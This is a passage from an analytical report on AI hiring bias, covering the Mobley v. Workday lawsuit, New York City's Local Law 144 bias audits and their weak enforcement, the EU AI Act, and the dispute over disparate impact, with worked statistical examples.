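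The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), issued in May by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, allowed other people to join the age discrimination claim. They had to be 40 or over and have applied through Workday since September 24, 2020, and Workday's AI had to have scored, sorted, ranked or screened them without recommending them. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the test for this step as a "low bar". The judge asked whether the plaintiffs had made substantial allegations of a shared policy, not whether the software was biased. The only immediate effect was that people who might qualify would receive a notice. Workday argued that there could be hundreds of millions of such people, since employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period.

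In March 2026, the judge held that the federal age discrimination law covers job applicants as well as employees, according to HR Dive. On June 22, the judge let claims under California law proceed even for people who lived and applied elsewhere, because Workday allegedly runs its tools from its headquarters in the state. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that the judge also kept a claim that the software can screen out disabled people through proxies such as employment gaps. The judge dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants and struck out an argument based on Workday's hiring of its own staff, because the plaintiffs did not have permission to add either (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). In July, the judge refused to let Workday appeal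 the age ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

No court has found that Workday's software discriminates. In its rulings, the court assumed that the plaintiffs' allegations were true and decided which claims could go forward.

On September 14, the plaintiffs asked the judge to certify the case as a class action. Workday replied on November 10 with two filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises. In one, Workday opposes the class action and describes itself as a software vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge". In the other, it asks the judge to break up the group claiming age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday argues that for the overwhelming majority of them there is no evidence that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their applications. The judge will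 hear both matters on March 9, 2027.

### What the Workday evidence can prove

A hundred rejections in a row may look like proof of bias, but long runs of rejection are common. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance of success, independently of the others, someone who sent 100 would receive no offer about once in 2,700 times. But people's chances differ. For someone with a 2 percent chance each time, the probability of no offer is:

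$$(1-0.02)^{100} \approx 0.13, \text{ or } 13 \text{ percent}$$

Many people of every race and age will have a run of rejections like Mobley's, and they are the people most likely to sue. His experience is a reason to test the software, but it can't show that the software is biased.

Workday says the people who joined the case reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. If the AI had caused most of the rejections, these applicants should have done better at the employers without it. This is a fair point against the idea that software alone kept them out of work. It is weaker evidence against a modest bias, because people joined the case after repeated rejections, so their results would be poor at both kinds of employer.

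A better test would compare how often the software recommends older and younger applicants for the same job, as Bommasani and colleagues did by race with the pymetrics records. The plaintiffs have had trouble getting the data for such a test. Workday says publicly that it tests its products rigorously to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. But *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that a magistrate judge ruled in May 2026 that the plaintiffs may not see the test data, because Workday's lawyers had curated it and used the results to give legal advice. The judge also ruled that Workday does not control its customers' applicant records, though some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for them.

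According to Workday, the data the plaintiffs did obtain contains no ages, and their expert neither analysed age nor gave an opinion on what caused the rejections. The case could therefore end without anyone measuring whether the software treats older applicants worse. Workday's refusal to share its tests is not evidence of bias, since a company may keep legal advice private whatever the results, but outsiders have no reason to rely on tests they can't examine.

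The number of lawsuits is also a poor measure of how often hiring software discriminates. Claims Journal notes that few have been filed, perhaps because many applicants do not know when an employer uses AI and because suing over new technology is complicated.

### Counting incidents

Incident databases collect reports of harm from AI systems to give a wider view. The AI Incident Database, one of the best known, relies largely on news coverage. Bano and Zowghi (2026), researchers at the Australian science agency CSIRO, describe a 2025 study in which they reviewed reported incidents by hand. Almost half involved a diversity or inclusion issue, most prominently discrimination by race, gender or age.

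Some kinds of incident are far more likely to be reported than others, so that doesn't mean almost half of the harm from AI is discrimination. Here is an invented example with three kinds of incident.

| Kind of incident | Actual number | Share reported | Number in the database | Share of the database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful arrest after a face match | 20 | 50% | 10 | 20% |
| Offensive answer from a chatbot | 1,000 | 3% | 30 | 60% |
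| Biased rejection of a job applicant | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 20% |

Biased rejections make up about 91 percent of the actual incidents but only a fifth of the database. An arrest has a named victim and a court file, and anyone can post a screenshot of an offensive answer, but a rejected applicant usually cannot tell that the software was biased. Reporting could also inflate the count of bias incidents, because journalists have looked for algorithmic bias for a decade and may find more of it than of some newer problem.

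Incident counts can also hide differences in scale, since a database may count the Dutch scandal and a single offensive picture as one incident each. The category in the CSIRO study is also broad, because a diversity or inclusion issue need not involve unlawful discrimination or even a decision about a person. A rise in incidents from one year to the next may reflect worse systems, wider use of AI or more press attention.

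Incident reports are more useful for learning how systems fail than for estimating how often they do. Bano and Zowghi traced the harms to several points in development, including training data that lacked diversity and too little attention to inclusion during design and deployment. An auditor can use such a list to decide what to test. Estimating the failure rate also requires the total number of decisions, which a police force could supply by recording every face search and its result.

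### Whether other AI risks deserve more attention

Some people accept that algorithmic bias is real but think other dangers from AI matter more. In May 2023, hundreds of scientists and technology executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement came from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation.

The case for giving catastrophic risks more attention rests on scale. The Dutch scandal harmed tens of thousands of families. A disaster that killed 1 percent of humanity would kill about 80 million people, so even a one-in-a-thousand chance of it means an expected 80,000 deaths. On this reasoning, an unlikely risk that nobody has yet seen happen can deserve more attention than measured discrimination.

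Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote *Gender Shades*, and several colleagues have objected that talking about hypothetical disasters distracts from the people AI systems already harm. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a version of this claim in survey experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. Reading about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about those risks but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias. Immediate harms worried them more throughout. The experiments measured only public opinion, so governments or charities may still shift money from one problem to the other.

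The argument from scale is a good reason to work on catastrophic risks but a poor one for neglecting bias, because the two often do not compete for the same resources. Detroit's rule on face matches, for example, took no resources from research on dangerous AI. Some measures help with both, such as giving outside auditors access to systems and requiring companies to report serious incidents. When a regulator has to divide a fixed number of staff between the two, the size of the possible harm should count heavily, as should the chance that the work will succeed. That chance is easier to judge for a fault that auditors can measure before and after a correction.

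## Audits required by law, and whether they find bias

Workday did not have to show its bias tests to the people suing it, and most vendors publish little about theirs. In July 2023, under Local Law 144, New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to make employers publish bias audits of commercial hiring software. The law is the best available test of whether mandatory audits find bias.

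### What New York City requires

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from screening candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

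The city's rules set the minimum an audit must include. If a tool selects people, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios for each sex, for seven racial or ethnic groups, and for each combination of sex and race. That makes 23 ratios. If a tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median applicant instead of the selection rate. The summary must also give the number of people whose sex or race is unknown.

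The rules include an example in which a vendor supplies records from several employers. Here are four of its 14 combined groups.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| Hispanic women | 190 | 82 | 43.2% | 0.827 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

Native American women have the only ratio below 0.8, but there are only 17 of them, and the gap could easily be due to chance ($z$ is about 0.9). The ratio for black men passes the four-fifths rule, yet that gap is statistically significant by the usual test ($z$ is about 2.5). The city does not require a significance test, so someone who scans the summary for ratios below 0.8 would notice the gap for Native American women but miss the one for black men, which has stronger evidence behind it. The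 auditor could also leave Native American women out, because the rules let auditors omit any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data.

New York City's law does not cover age or disability, both of which are at issue in the Workday case. Auditors do not have to check whether a tool's scores predict good work, or report results for each position. Software that only searches for potential candidates or invites them to apply is exempt. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, an employer can keep using a tool after a bad audit result, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

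### Why a missing audit is not proof of a breach

About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers for audit reports and notices, searching as a job seeker would (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5 percent) and notices from 13 (3 percent).

The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have sent notices by email or posted their audits where the students did not look. Some may also have decided the law did not apply. The rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

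Suppose an employer bases its decisions 40 percent on a software score, 30 percent on interviews and 30 percent on experience. The law covers the software. If the employer changes the weights to 33 percent for the score, 34 for interviews and 33 for experience, the law no longer covers it, even though the software is the same. Outsiders cannot see the weights. The research institute Data & Society warned about the law's narrow definition of covered software in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*.

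Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an employer has published no audit and the public cannot tell whether it is breaking the law or is exempt from it. They calculate a theoretical maximum fine of $547,500 a year, but a discrimination lawsuit that cites a published ratio could cost an employer much more. Employers with poor results have the most reason not to publish, so the public audits probably make hiring tools look better than they are.

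### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had received only two complaints about hiring tools in that period, Hoodline (2026) reports. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75 percent never reached the agency responsible. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt add that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

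City staff checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as audit quality and the auditor's independence. Nobody has established how many were actual violations. All 32 companies had published something, so neither check could measure how many employers had ignored the law altogether.

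The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That is a weak defence, because the agency had relied mainly on complaints, and applicants rarely know enough to complain. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations nobody had reported, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt, who describe the reply, work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits.

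Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The agency also has more money and staff, and algorithmic decisions are among its priorities.

New York City's recent laws concern the city's own use of AI. The New York City Council's *City Council Establishes New AI Oversight Office, Other AI Initiatives* (2025) announced an office to oversee the city's systems, and its *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how AI tools affect city employees. Neither changes what a private employer's audit must contain.

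### What the published audits found

The most complete study of the audits is *Auditing the Audits* (2025), by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues. They searched for hundreds of hours and found 116 audits, published in 44 reports by November 2024. Only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the US by revenue, had audits among these.

In 53 percent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together. This is compatible with Wright and colleagues' finding that 96 percent of individual ratios in their smaller sample were above 0.8. If an audit has 23 ratios and each independently has a 4 percent chance of being low, at least one will be low about 60 percent of the time.

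The audits required by the law have therefore revealed some disparities, but many of the low ratios may come from very small groups. Only 41 percent of the sets of results with a low ratio included a non-white group with a rate less than four-fifths of the white rate. The rest had no clear pattern.

Missing data make the results still harder to interpret. In 83 percent of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could change the results by assuming that everyone with missing data belonged to one group and that the tool had selected either all or none of them.

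The city's own example shows how the calculation works. It lists 390 black applicants, of whom the tool selected 170, and another 250 people whose race or sex is unknown. If all 250 were black, the true selection rate for black applicants would lie between these limits:

$$\frac{170}{390+250} = 27\% \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{170+250}{390+250} = 66\%$$

The published impact ratio is 0.84, but given a white selection rate of 52 percent, the actual ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27. It is very unlikely that all the missing people are black. But if only 38 of them were, matching the black share of the other applicants, and the tool rejected all 38, the ratio would fall to 0.77.

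Across the real audits that disclosed the number of people with missing data, 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.8 under the extreme assumption. The share falls to 28 percent if the people with missing data resemble the rest. These figures are not estimates of how many tools are biased, since the missing data could also make a ratio look worse than it is. Researchers who studied tax audits inferred people's race, but the city forbids auditors to do this for applicants, so they can't narrow the range that way.

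### How a biased tool can pass

The city lets auditors pool records from different employers and kinds of job. Pooling can hide disparities, as it did with pymetrics. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's own example appears to merge all the employers' data.

An employer using a tool for the first time can rely on an audit that includes none of its own records. Later it must contribute its records, but they may be a tiny part of the total. Gerchick and colleagues found that reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably shared results from the same analyses of HireVue's tools. A job seeker reading one of these reports could not tell how that employer's applicants had fared.

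If there are too few real records, the auditor may use test data, for which the city sets no standards. Gerchick and colleagues found an audit that used scores from a random number generator. Random scores give every group about the same chance of a high score, so the impact ratios will be close to 1 even if the real tool is biased.

Using the median can hide bias too. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. But if 18 of the 20 highest scorers are men and the employer interviews only those 20, it selects 18 percent of the men and 2 percent of the women, a ratio of 0.11. In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) used theoretical examples and data from a real recruitment system to show that the city's measure can underestimate bias in this way. They worked at Holistic AI, which sells audits.

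An audit can also cover too little of the hiring process. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the rules do not specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole decision. An audit of the tool alone would miss a recruiter who overrides the tool's recommendations more often for one group, as judges did with bail scores in Kentucky.

Even accurate ratios for the whole process would not measure how well the tool identifies people who can do the work. A lottery would usually pass the audit if enough people applied, though it would select people regardless of ability. An auditor would need a separate measure of quality, as in the hospital study. For hiring, that could be later performance at work.

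The auditor's incentives are another weakness. The rules disqualify anyone who helped develop the tool, or who works for or has a financial interest in its vendor or the employer using it. But the vendor or employer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may lose future work by reporting unfavorable results. The city keeps no list of approved auditors.

One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' demographic data were missing, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. This is suspicious, but it does not prove that fees influenced the auditor, because clients may have withheld audits that their tools failed.

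### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act regulates how companies build and use high-risk systems, which include software for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems* (Deman, 2026) describes the Act as a product safety law. The Act's main provisions on bias concern risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. It also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions.

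The EU AI Act requires developers of hiring systems to examine their training data for bias, which could catch faults that New York's impact ratios miss. A developer may notice, for example, that the data reflect a past manager's preferences. The act also lets developers process sensitive personal data to correct bias, under certain conditions. But it does not require employers to publish impact ratios. Under Article 43, developers of hiring systems can assess their own compliance, so the process is even less independent than an audit by a paid outsider.

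Deman argues that the act can reduce bias as a technical fault but is poorly suited to deciding when a disparity amounts to discrimination, a question it leaves to existing equality law. She also finds that the act does not fully address bias that emerges only after people start using a system.

There is no evidence yet on how well these duties work. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for hiring and similar uses ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026).

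### The dispute over disparate impact

Impact ratios matter in US law mainly because of the disparate impact doctrine. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies, through Executive Order 14281, to give low priority to enforcing that doctrine. The order's central argument is that the threat of lawsuits pushes companies to balance their decisions by race.

The argument can apply even though the law does not require quotas. Suppose a company's hiring test has an impact ratio of 0.7 for black applicants. The company could defend the test by proving that it is job-related, but the research and lawyers would be expensive. It might be cheaper to quietly favour black applicants until the ratio rises above 0.8. That would be unlawful disparate treatment, but a rejected white applicant would have trouble proving it.

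Local Law 144 could strengthen this incentive, because it requires employers to publish their ratios but not evidence that their tools predict performance. But more than half of the published audits included a ratio below 0.8, so many employers evidently did not adjust every figure to clear the threshold. The audits cannot show whether other employers did.

Fourteen state attorneys general defended the doctrine in September 2026, in joint guidance published by the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office. They argue that a president cannot use an executive order to change laws passed by Congress or the states. They add that the doctrine forbids only unjustified disparities, and that a company's specific needs can justify a disparity in hiring. They also say the doctrine can expose disguised intentional discrimination.

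The attorneys general are right that the order did not repeal the statute, though it can still leave more of the enforcement to states and private lawsuits. They are also right that the law allows justified disparities, so it does not demand quotas. But it could still encourage them, because a company may prefer an unofficial quota to the cost of a legal defence. Cheaper ways to test whether a hiring tool works would weaken that incentive, whichever side wins the legal dispute.

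New York City modelled the impact ratio in its audits on federal guidelines that the Justice Department's lawyers declared unconstitutional in June 2026. The formula is part of the city's own rules, so the audits do not depend on what happens to the federal guidelines.

### What audits cost, and whether they mislead

Employers can object that an annual audit costs money and that they may learn little from it. The calculations themselves cost little. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), by Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, describes software that their audit firm, Eticas.ai, built to automate the city's tests. Collecting applicants' demographic data takes more effort, and publishing a low ratio carries a legal risk. Wright and colleagues note that no federal body has offered to protect employers who disclose their results under a local law.

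The objection is stronger against fuller audits. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) proposes that audits cover how the company governs the system and what risks it creates, in addition to the ratios. Studying whether scores predict performance would take even longer, since the employer has to hire people and see how they do. A small employer may never hire enough people for a reliable answer, so it makes sense to ask the vendor to do that study across its clients, while still checking selection rates separately for each position.

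Critics worry that superficial audits make bad tools look good, and some claims made about these audits support them. Gerchick and colleagues describe a vendor that said its audit ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", though the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. Another audit used only test data and marked every result green.

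Companies that present their ratios as proof of fairness could reassure employers and applicants who would otherwise have been cautious. But without compulsory publication, researchers could not have found the low ratios or the faults in the audits. The critics' evidence is a good reason to stop companies from making this claim, but a weaker reason to abolish the audits.

### Reforms and the evidence for them

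The best-supported reform is to report results for each position, which Bommasani and colleagues recommend based on the pymetrics records. Many positions have too few applicants for a reliable test, so regulators would also need to set a minimum sample size and require a correction for the number of tests.

Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register each audit with the city before using a tool, and that the city publish the audits in one place and keep the old ones. Their own search is good evidence for this, because some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, and the researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. But a register would not solve null compliance unless employers who consider themselves exempt also had to declare their tools.

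The same researchers want auditors to measure disparities at the cut-offs employers actually use, and to report how the tool treated people whose race or sex is unknown. Both changes address faults in the existing audits and would need little new data. The researchers also propose covering traits such as age, disability and pregnancy, but employers would then have to collect more sensitive information, which some applicants would decline to give.

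Evidence on who should pay the auditor comes from pollution control. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. Because the changes were made together, the experiment does not show how much the payment alone mattered. Rechecking would also be harder in hiring, because a second auditor would need the same applicant records.

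Lack of access to records limits outside researchers even more than auditors. Bommasani and colleagues had access to pymetrics's data only until December 2025. They worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data, and recommend that legislators consider requiring vendors to share it. The EU already requires online platforms with at least 45 million users there to give researchers access to data. A similar rule for hiring vendors would have to protect applicants' privacy, but it would let researchers examine companies that would not share their data voluntarily.
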